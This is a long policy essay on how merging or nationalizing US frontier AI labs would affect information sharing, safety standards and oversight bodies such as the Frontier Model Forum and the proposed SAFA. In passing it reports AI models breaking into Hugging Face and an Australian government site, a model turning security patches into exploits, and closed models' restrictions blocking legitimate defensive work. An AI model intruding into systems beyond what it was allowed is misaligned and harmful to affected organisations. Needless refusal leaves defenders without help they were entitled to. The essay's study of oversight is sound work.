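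Suppose a software company needs 60 days to find and repair the flaws a new model could exploit, and officials take 45 days to release the warning. If the lag is four months, or about 120 days, the company finishes with 15 days to spare. If officials take 90 days instead, it finishes a month late. With a lag of 64 days, as with Kimi, the company finishes nearly six weeks late even if officials take only 45 days.

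The program's staff would often notice a danger during testing, before the closed model reaches the public and the published lags start. Two months of testing would lengthen Kimi's lag from 64 days to about 124, enough for the faster warning to arrive in time. The delay before declassification would then matter more than small differences between estimates of the lag, and it is the only part of the calculation that the government controls directly.

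On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as unusually good at hacking. On 14 August, the Chinese lab Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the weights came out less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that had made Mythos alarming. Test results don't establish whether it did. GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on one for exploiting them.

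Lambert uses the same example to argue that people have exaggerated the danger. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of great harm, and he expected open-weight models to speed up existing trouble rather than cause a new kind. Critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a rush during what some people called "Black October". By the end of the month he still largely held his view but was "nervous about it". If he is right, a late warning about hacking would do damage but not be disastrous. That may not be true of biology. Making a biological weapon involves practical obstacles that software attacks don't, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in two months the way developers can patch software.

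A warning can also do harm by revealing too much. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had to publish each fix, but the fix also showed where the flaw was. A program that described a new weakness too precisely could give attackers similar help. It would do better to send the technical details privately to the people who maintain the software and tell everyone else only how urgent the danger was.

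### How a merger might change the lag

It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI's estimate of their lag fell to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch's estimate of four months was slightly above its three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

A merger could lengthen the lag. If the program withdrew its best models from public use, developers could no longer train their own models to imitate those models' answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that such copying explains why Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was weak at offensive hacking. Copying may transfer general ability better than skills a closed model refuses to display. If so, losing access would slow Moonshot's general progress more than its progress in hacking. If American labs also published less research, everyone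 would progress more slowly.

Open-weight developers may also stop publishing their strongest models. Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to @IT. RedMonk found that the wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights was generally getting longer, and that commercial reasons were replacing safety checks as the cause. A longer wait would leave more time for a warning to arrive before release, whatever the cause.

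Other factors could shorten the lag. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, and an American merger might lead it to spend more. Safety pauses would slow the program while its rivals continued. If someone stole the program's newest model and published it, the lag would disappear.

Outsiders would find the lag much harder to measure, whether it grew or shrank. Raschka could calculate his figures because anyone can test Claude Fable. If the best American models were secret, only the program and anyone it admitted would know how close the open-weight models were. The program would need to test each major open-weight release itself and use the results to set its deadline for declassifying warnings.

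### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Some companies outside the leading labs have already formed their own group. Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) counts roughly two dozen founders, while StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* counts more than 35. The founders included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir and Dell. Within about a week the Alliance had more than 120 members, among them the bank Capital One and the card company Visa. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not join.

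Most of the Open Secure AI Alliance's work is practical. Members contribute free software for defending AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and the systems those agents use. Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Amazon contributed a language for writing rules about what a program may access. The Alliance aims to give defenders tools they can inspect, adapt and control, according to its *AI security has to be built in the open*.

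The Alliance's closest equivalent to the Forum's exchange is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which it released in draft on 4 August. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The Alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected, and look for failures that recur across its members. It would then recommend safeguards based on those incidents instead of on vendors' advice. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* invited public comment.

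SAFE would differ from the Forum's exchange mainly in who takes part. The Forum's members build the models and mostly compare weaknesses in them. A bank that uses an AI agent could tell SAFE what the agent did in the bank's systems, which the developer might never learn otherwise. But the bank would not know whether a model still in testing could design a pathogen.

Most Alliance members, such as Visa and Capital One, could not join the Forum under its present rules because they don't develop frontier models. The best open-weight developers are only three to six months behind the leader and could pass the capability test. But a start-up might struggle to meet the other conditions, especially the three-year funding commitment. After a merger, the Forum could charge small developers less and admit software maintainers and large users of AI as a separate class of member.

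### Whether the Forum should move to these developers

Recruiting open-weight and smaller developers could let them act on a warning before it was too late, and the program might otherwise have no reliable way of reaching them. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models does not yet cover open ones. The Forum already has rules for handling sensitive warnings and people who know how to write them. Sending a declassified warning through such a body would be easier than finding and vetting a hundred companies during an emergency.

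Like most of the possible members abroad, these developers lack the models in which new dangers first appear, and would depend on the program for early warnings. They could offer some knowledge in return. Researchers can study the inner workings of an open-weight model directly, and AISI does some of its safety research that way. Defenders can also use an open-weight model when a closed one refuses to help. During the July attack, Hugging Face ran into closed models' built-in restrictions when it asked them for help, and turned to a Chinese GLM model instead. The program might learn from such users that its own safeguards were hindering defence. Still, these developers would receive more than they gave, so the Forum would need a promise from the government that warnings would come.

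Timing matters more for open-weight developers because nobody can recall released weights. OpenAI can fix a jailbreak in its own service for all users at once. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version, but people may keep the old one, remove its safeguards and run it where no one can monitor its use. Shared jailbreaks, which make up much of what the Forum now exchanges, would be less useful to these developers because an attacker can often retrain the model not to refuse. A warning about a dangerous capability would be more useful if it came before release, when the developer could still remove dangerous material from the training data, test for the capability, or keep the weights private.

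Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a developer will sometimes hold back its own product without, as far as is known, being ordered to. It used the time to strengthen safety controls and give selected security partners early access in controlled environments, though two weeks would not be enough to repair much of the world's software. Others have been less careful. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block offensive hacking. For models already in circulation, warnings would have to go to the people defending against them, which is a reason to recruit members like those of the Alliance as well as developers.

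Distrust might be the hardest objection to answer. The Forum's founders are the open-weight developers' largest competitors, and one of Anthropic's executives, Guillaume Princen, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Mazin Gilbert, who runs an AI foundation within the Linux Foundation, replied that closed models have vulnerabilities too, and that people can fix the ones they can see. A small developer that received a warning from the Forum might reasonably wonder whether it described a real danger or was meant to delay a cheaper product. After a merger, the developer would suspect the government instead, which could also punish it for ignoring the advice.

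The Alliance had a similar problem with Nvidia, which sells chips to many of its members. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) raised the concern that a single company largely directed the Alliance. In September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that offers competitors a neutral place to work together. By October hundreds of companies were waiting for the foundation to vet them, according to Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy. When Tech.eu reported doubts about whether rivals would really share information, Weatherford admitted that commercial interests would always play a part and pointed to the number of participants. That number is little evidence of how much they share, but the move at least removed one reason to withhold information. The Forum could remove the same reason by giving up its board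 of company representatives and finding a neutral host.

A neutral host would help less with Chinese developers, who publish the open-weight models that matter most here. In July the White House threatened sanctions over alleged copying and suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. But Moonshot and Z.ai could read a public notice without joining anything. If a dangerous ability was likely to appear in their next release, the program could publish a short description of it and a safe test for it, leaving out the method. It could send the same notice to the Forum's members with whatever further detail the law allowed.

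## Writing safety standards when the main developer is the state

Safety standards apply to every release, unlike warnings, which each cover one danger. They specify, for example, which tests developers have to run before a release and who has to approve the results. After a merger, many groups would still want such standards, including smaller developers, companies that use AI and governments abroad. Applying them to the national program would be harder, because the government that would normally enforce the rules would also own the developer.

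### How a standard comes to bind

Only part of the work behind a safety standard requires more than one developer. For example, a rule might require developers to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. Someone has to write the rule, the people it affects have to accept it, and companies or lawmakers have to adopt it. Then someone has to check whether developers comply and penalize those that don't.

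| Step | What happens in the pathogen example | Does it need several developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts choose the tests and decide what counts as a dangerous result | No, but a draft based on one family of models may not suit others |
| Agreement | Developers, users and evaluators settle on one text | Yes, if the aim is to stop rivals from undercutting one another |
| Adoption | Companies promise to run the tests, or customers or laws require them | No |
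| Checking | Outsiders repeat the tests or inspect the records | No, but the outsiders must be independent of the developer |
| Penalty | A developer that skipped the tests pays a fine, or loses customers or permission to sell | Only if the penalty is that customers go elsewhere |

Rival labs need to agree on safety standards because a careful lab can fall behind a careless one. If Google spends a month on pathogen tests and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI can release its model first. In a national program, the director could order the tests, and no other American lab would gain from skipping them. But a director racing against China would have the same reason to skip the tests as Google has now.

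*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) already gives drafters material to work from. It compares frontier developers' own safety frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree and differ. After a merger, there might be only one American framework left to compare. The pace of AI development is a problem with or without a merger. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). A standard that took a year to agree on could therefore describe models that few people still used.

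Checking compliance with safety standards is less developed than drafting them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have access similar to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

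OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. A standard could set the minimum access an assessor must have. It would be just as useful after a merger, because without it the program's director could decide how much to show assessors.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Frontier Model Forum identifies good practice and helps develop standards, but it has no legal power to enforce them. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a second body that would be more directly involved in testing and auditing. They provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

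The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. Hassabis proposed an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. It would set the benchmark scores at which a model counted as "frontier-class". At first, labs would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

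The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. The labs would help design them at first, but the body would later write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs so that nobody could tune a model to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog's board to have an independent majority and hoped the body would be running "before year-end". Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the three labs all wanted outside testing before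 release and a body that could certify compliance and limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

The White House considered a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, but a draft executive order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. It says the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

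OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spelling out how labs should keep their existing voluntary promises, and accrediting independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The government's testing center already did some of this work, though some members doubted that it had the resources to do enough. No one had set out how SAFA would enforce its rules.

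The companies also faced a dispute over whom SAFA should cover. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but they could be included later if they built a sufficiently capable model. SAFA would set the capability threshold, so its founders might influence which of their competitors had to undergo extra tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

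Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies writing them. Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Adding seats to the board might satisfy Gomez but probably wouldn't satisfy Zuckerberg.

SAFA was still a plan in early December 2026. There was no reliable report of a launch, and the companies' target extended into 2027. They had discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Reports differ on how far those talks had gone.

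A merger would absorb all three founders. If it came before the launch, SAFA would probably never open. If it came afterwards, much of SAFA's work could still be useful, since auditors need accreditation and hospitals need a common form for reporting incidents even with only one large developer. But SAFA would have to find new funders, and it would be trying to hold a government to its rules without the legal power to enforce them.

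### What the comparison with FINRA leaves out

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It also licenses people who work in the industry, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

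Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulating bodies and oversee them. The version of SAFA reported in September would have been funded by industry, like FINRA, but would have had no federal supervisor. Industry funding is roughly the part of the FINRA model that critics complain about.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but used it on no firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has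 its own reasons to find bad brokers, but FINRA's failure to label any firm is still hard to defend.

FINRA has many members, so it can punish one without losing most of its income. If an AI standards body had one large member, that member could threaten its whole budget, and expelling the member would leave the body with almost nobody to regulate. Federal supervision would also help less than it does in finance. The president appoints the SEC's commissioners and would presumably control the national program, so the supervisor and the developer would have the same superior.

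In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and co-authors Tabassi and Duffy point out another difference. FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. Inspections of frontier models soon would, and a body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies. If the government restricted its findings too tightly, the body could become an arm of the intelligence services, but with too few restrictions it might avoid looking into the most dangerous capabilities.

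Their remedy is to separate three jobs. One group, funded only by neutral sources outside the industry, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Each company would make a single commitment, lasting several years, to provide both money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

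This design would survive a merger better than SAFA, since none of the three jobs requires rival developers. But what counts as neutral funding would have to change. A federal grant could help keep standards independent of OpenAI today, but if the government owned OpenAI, that grant would come from the developer's owner.

### Smaller developers and companies that use AI

The private developers left outside the program would be the easiest to hold to safety standards, because the government could regulate them like other companies. But the standards might unintentionally exempt some of their models. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier threshold and keep updating the benchmarks as AI improved. If officials raised the threshold to keep pace with the program's best model, an outside model could fall below it while being as good at hacking as the models that caused alarm in 2026.

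A threshold based on danger would avoid this. A model that could help a novice produce a pathogen would need safeguards regardless of how it ranked against other models. The program's staff would be well placed to judge what such a model could do, but they should not have the final word on the rules for everyone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and that their expertise should inform standards set by a government authority. In a merged system, the program might instead write strict rules for small competitors and exempt itself.

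US states might also set rules for private developers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and allow officials to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California has also passed laws on independent verification organisations and a public registry of AI auditors. These auditors will need technical rules to apply, and a body like SAFA or the Forum could offer a draft.

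California could impose such rules on a start-up in San Francisco, but probably not on a federal program in the same city unless Congress agreed, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. An AI developer that moved from private to federal ownership might therefore lose a regulator as it became more powerful.

Banks, hospitals and other companies that use AI would need standards for a different reason. A bank that dislikes one developer's safety record can now buy from another. After a merger, it might have only one American supplier of the strongest models, so it could not punish that supplier by leaving. A standard could still help it decide which tasks to give the model and how closely to supervise it.

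Users can already follow some safety rules. The Australian law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), advises organisations to map where they use AI, check supplier contracts for AI-specific risks and include AI in their incident plans. None of this depends on how many developers exist. A common reporting form would also help. If 20 hospitals described similar failures in the same way, they would be much more likely to notice that one model was causing them. The Open Secure AI Alliance could draft the form for its proposed exchange.

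Users of AI models are perhaps the most secure market for an outside standards body. They would far outnumber developers and have a direct interest in honest standards, and even modest fees from them could support the body. But users would know much less about the models than the program would, so they could write good rules for using a model without being able to say whether it was safe to build.

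### Regulators abroad

Foreign regulators would want standards because the program's model might operate in their countries. The European Union's AI Act, the most developed example, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR AI, expected enforcement to be gradual because companies could not change their practices overnight.

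An American national program that sold a general-purpose model to European businesses would have much the same duties under the EU AI Act as OpenAI does now. The Act exempts AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a commercial product would still be covered even if soldiers also used it. But the program could sell Europe a weaker model and keep a stronger one for defence, and European officials would have no right under the Act to inspect the stronger one.

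Australia announced its own regime on 10 November 2026, the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties for companies that build frontier AI and want to operate in Australia. These companies would have to keep security controls at every stage, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise.

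The plan has no draft law or starting date, and the government has not defined which companies count as frontier AI companies or which incidents would require a report. It has also not decided whether to protect companies that volunteer information. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting the use of such disclosures in enforcement action against a company. The government's announcement did not include these limits, although the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar.

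A standards body could help fill each of these gaps, for example by proposing a definition of a reportable incident that several countries might share. A merger would make it much more awkward to require evaluation. Today Australia can require OpenAI to accept an independent evaluator or leave the market. After a merger, it would be requiring the United States government, its main military ally, to let outsiders examine a model that might also serve American defence. The Australian regulator might prefer to accept an American assurance instead.

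Kahn notes that many foreign drug regulators rely heavily on decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, and suggests that an American AI standards body might become a similar reference point. But regulators trust the FDA's approval partly because the FDA doesn't make drugs. An American body certifying its own government's model would find it harder to win trust. Even without a merger, Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body, and recommend reserving seats on it for allied governments.

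Foreign governments could also write standards together. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies and countries that signed the Paris Call pledged to develop and follow common technical standards, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government safety institutes suit this work because they have technical expertise and can bring others together. It considers three possible groups: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group that includes both the United States and China, and one open to the whole world.

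After an American merger, these institutes would have little power over the program unless it wanted something from their countries, such as customers, data centres or intelligence. A regulator's threat to close its market works only on a developer that wants to sell there.

### Holding the program to a standard

A program that kept its best models for government use could fall outside nearly every regime described so far. Kahn points out that rules that apply when a company sells a model don't cover one that a foreign state builds for its own military. The same is true at home. Hassabis would eventually require tests before a model is deployed in the American market, but a national program might use a powerful model internally for a year without selling it.

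The program could voluntarily adopt an outside standard, perhaps to reassure Congress or to show allies that its methods met a recognised test. Private labs already make similar promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But a promise has little force if outsiders can't check whether it is kept.

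Congress could make the standard compulsory in the law that created the program. It would have to decide who could change the standard and who could grant exceptions. If the director had both powers, the standard would do little to constrain the director. A stronger law would name an outside body to maintain the text and require the program to explain each departure in writing to a congressional committee with access to classified material.

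Outsiders could write some safety rules for a model they cannot see. They could require that a team separate from the developers approve each large training run, that somebody repeat the safety tests after every major change, and that the program keep records of any tests it skipped. These rules would not reveal how a model works or go out of date whenever a new one appeared. Other rules require more knowledge of the models. For example, nobody could set a sensible maximum score on a hacking test without knowing roughly what the newest models can do.

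Nguyen and colleagues also give a scientific reason to prefer such rules. They argue that researchers cannot yet measure the safety of frontier models with much confidence, and that a certificate for one version of a model soon loses its value. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. But a program could follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model, so process rules would need to be combined with tests of the model itself, including some the program had not seen in advance.

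Test results could be partly public. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: an open rating, detailed findings that only the lab sees, and classified information about dangerous capabilities. In a national program, the lab and the government would be the same organisation, so the middle level would need rethinking. Sending the detailed findings to an independent board or to Congress would preserve some of that level's value.

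Penalties would be more difficult, because a fine would only move public money from one government account to another. Car regulation shows how enforcement usually works. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, as the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) explains. The agency can be strict with carmakers because it doesn't sell cars. A government that owned the only American carmaker might hesitate to publish bad crash test results before an election.

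For a national program, Congress would need penalties that affected people or plans. It could hold back part of the program's budget until an auditor confirmed that the program met the standard, or suspend its authority to start larger training runs. If the state owned the program but a private firm or university ran it under contract, the government could also cut the contractor's fee or replace the contractor. That would restore a little of the pressure that customers now put on private developers. These penalties would work only if officials were willing to accept a delay, which might be hard if they believed China was a few months behind.

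### Whether a government consortium could do the work

A sceptic could say that none of this requires the Forum or SAFA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, already runs an AI consortium that would still exist after a merger. It began in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium, with about 200 partners from industry, universities and elsewhere, and grew to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it is now called the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and is recruiting again.

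The consortium is much broader than the Forum and can bring together developers, users and academics who would never join a group of frontier labs. Its six task groups overlap with much of the Forum's own work, covering testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, measurement science, the biases and limits of generative tools, documentation, and chemical and biological security. If the Forum's six members merged, the Forum would have no members left, but the consortium would keep most of its own.

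The consortium's record is much less persuasive. FedScoop found that NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium may have done useful work in private, but outsiders cannot name a standard it has produced. Its new name also leaves out the word "safety", and the Trump administration has asked it to develop measurement that will "promote the development of AI". Better measurement can serve safety too, but a consortium with that aim might be slow to recommend a rule that delayed a release.

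The government's testing center shows how quickly political support can disappear. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

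Some people think a closer connection to the White House could bring CAISSI more influence and money, and it might. The center could use both. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, though more than three times the Forum's 2025 revenue. But more money would not settle whether the center could stay independent. After a merger, an official at CAISSI or NIST who published an unwelcome standard could embarrass the president's own project.

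An industry body would be more independent than NIST only if most of its money came from users, foreign developers or philanthropies and it could publish without the program's permission. Even then, it would know less than NIST about classified models, because NIST's staff could get security clearances more easily.

NIST and an outside body could divide the work. NIST could develop ways of measuring dangerous capabilities, with help from the consortium and from government laboratories that handle classified information. The outside body could use those measurements to write the standards and accredit the auditors, with smaller developers, users and allied governments taking part. If officials stopped publishing their methods, as CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, the outside body would have to rely on older or weaker tests, but it could still say publicly that the program had refused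 to supply better ones.

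## Partial control that leaves the labs separate

A government can gain a great deal of power over AI developers without merging them, as the American government began to do in 2026. Officials tested unreleased models, tried to phase one company out of federal work and collected safety promises from six. The developers stayed separate, so the Frontier Model Forum still had members who could check one another. But the government also began to bring those members together, and it kept some of the rules it worked out with them secret. Both changes could shrink the Forum's work even without a merger.

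### Why Washington might never need a merger

Adam Thierer uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, but others use the phrase for any mix of measures that lets a government control an industry without fully owning it. For AI, the milder measures include reports on test results and government staff stationed inside a lab. Stronger ones would let officials approve a lab's customers, license its large training runs or appoint its directors. People who use the phrase in this wider sense expect Washington to adopt such measures a few at a time as its national security worries grow, and to resort to a single project only if those measures fail.

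The best argument for partial control is that officials rarely need to own a lab to get what they want from it. A government that fears foreign spies can set security rules for the lab's computers, and one that fears hackers can decide who may buy the lab's models. It can do either without selling chatbots or paying the lab's staff. American officials also tend to credit competition for the country's lead in AI, so they would hesitate to end it during a race with China.

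The price is another obstacle. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. At those values, the two companies alone would cost about $3.4 trillion. The Forum's other four members build AI inside much larger businesses, and the government would have to separate the labs from those businesses before taking them over. Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take the labs without paying, but that would mean a legal fight with some of the richest companies in the world.

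So far, events support the forecast that Washington would not merge the labs. They give less support to the idea that government control would grow steadily as alarm rose. One of the year's harshest measures, the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, came in March, four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In September, after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, the president responded with a page of voluntary promises.

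Even if the labs eventually merged, the Forum would probably face a period of partial control first. Governments usually move more slowly than AI does, so officials would probably try lighter measures for several years and go further if those fell short. A serious objection is that the obstacles to a merger may look large only because officials are still fairly calm. If a president came to believe that the next model might decide a war or escape human control, Congress could find the money and change the law. One year's events can't rule this out.

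### Testing before release

Under the lightest arrangement, a developer lets the government test a model before its public release. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had made in 2024. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as every major American frontier lab, although they did not include Amazon and Meta, both members of the Forum.

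Developers often give the center a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A developer may choose to improve its product after the tests, but the center can't require it to. In May the center still had no permanent basis in law.

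These agreements connect each company to the government but not to the other companies. If the center's staff found the same weakness in models from OpenAI and xAI, they might be the only people who knew that both companies' models had it. They could warn both developers, but a finding from a classified test might reach only employees with security clearances. A Google engineer who wanted to tell someone at Microsoft about a jailbreak would still do better to use the Forum.

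On 4 August the White House presented leading developers with a second scheme, which covers closed models whose state-of-the-art abilities threaten national security. A developer can submit such a model, nearly finished, up to 30 days before release for review by officials from several agencies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

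During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees would apparently have limited use of it. This rule would close a gap, because companies often use a powerful model internally before anyone outside has examined it. It could also interrupt the developer's own safety tests in the last month before release. If another Forum member reported a new jailbreak during that month, the developer's staff might be unable to try it on the model about to be released.

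The companies at the meeting accepted the framework, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Critics who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies know them. Thierer, who wants lighter rules, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian-led body oversee frontier AI, argued that oversight should happen where people can see and question it.

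Smaller developers also have a commercial worry. Customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and a company that builds open-weight models does not know whether it could submit one for review. The Forum's published briefs may be the best guide smaller developers have to what the large labs consider good practice. But Forum members who know the real thresholds might not be allowed to publish them, so the Forum's public advice could fall behind what its members do in private.

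### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the one-page text at length. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which assumes that the companies will stay separate.

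Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent directors will receive the findings and oversee the repairs.

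The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as complete, according to Basu. If Sacks's view prevails, the promises will continue to depend on each company's willingness to keep them.

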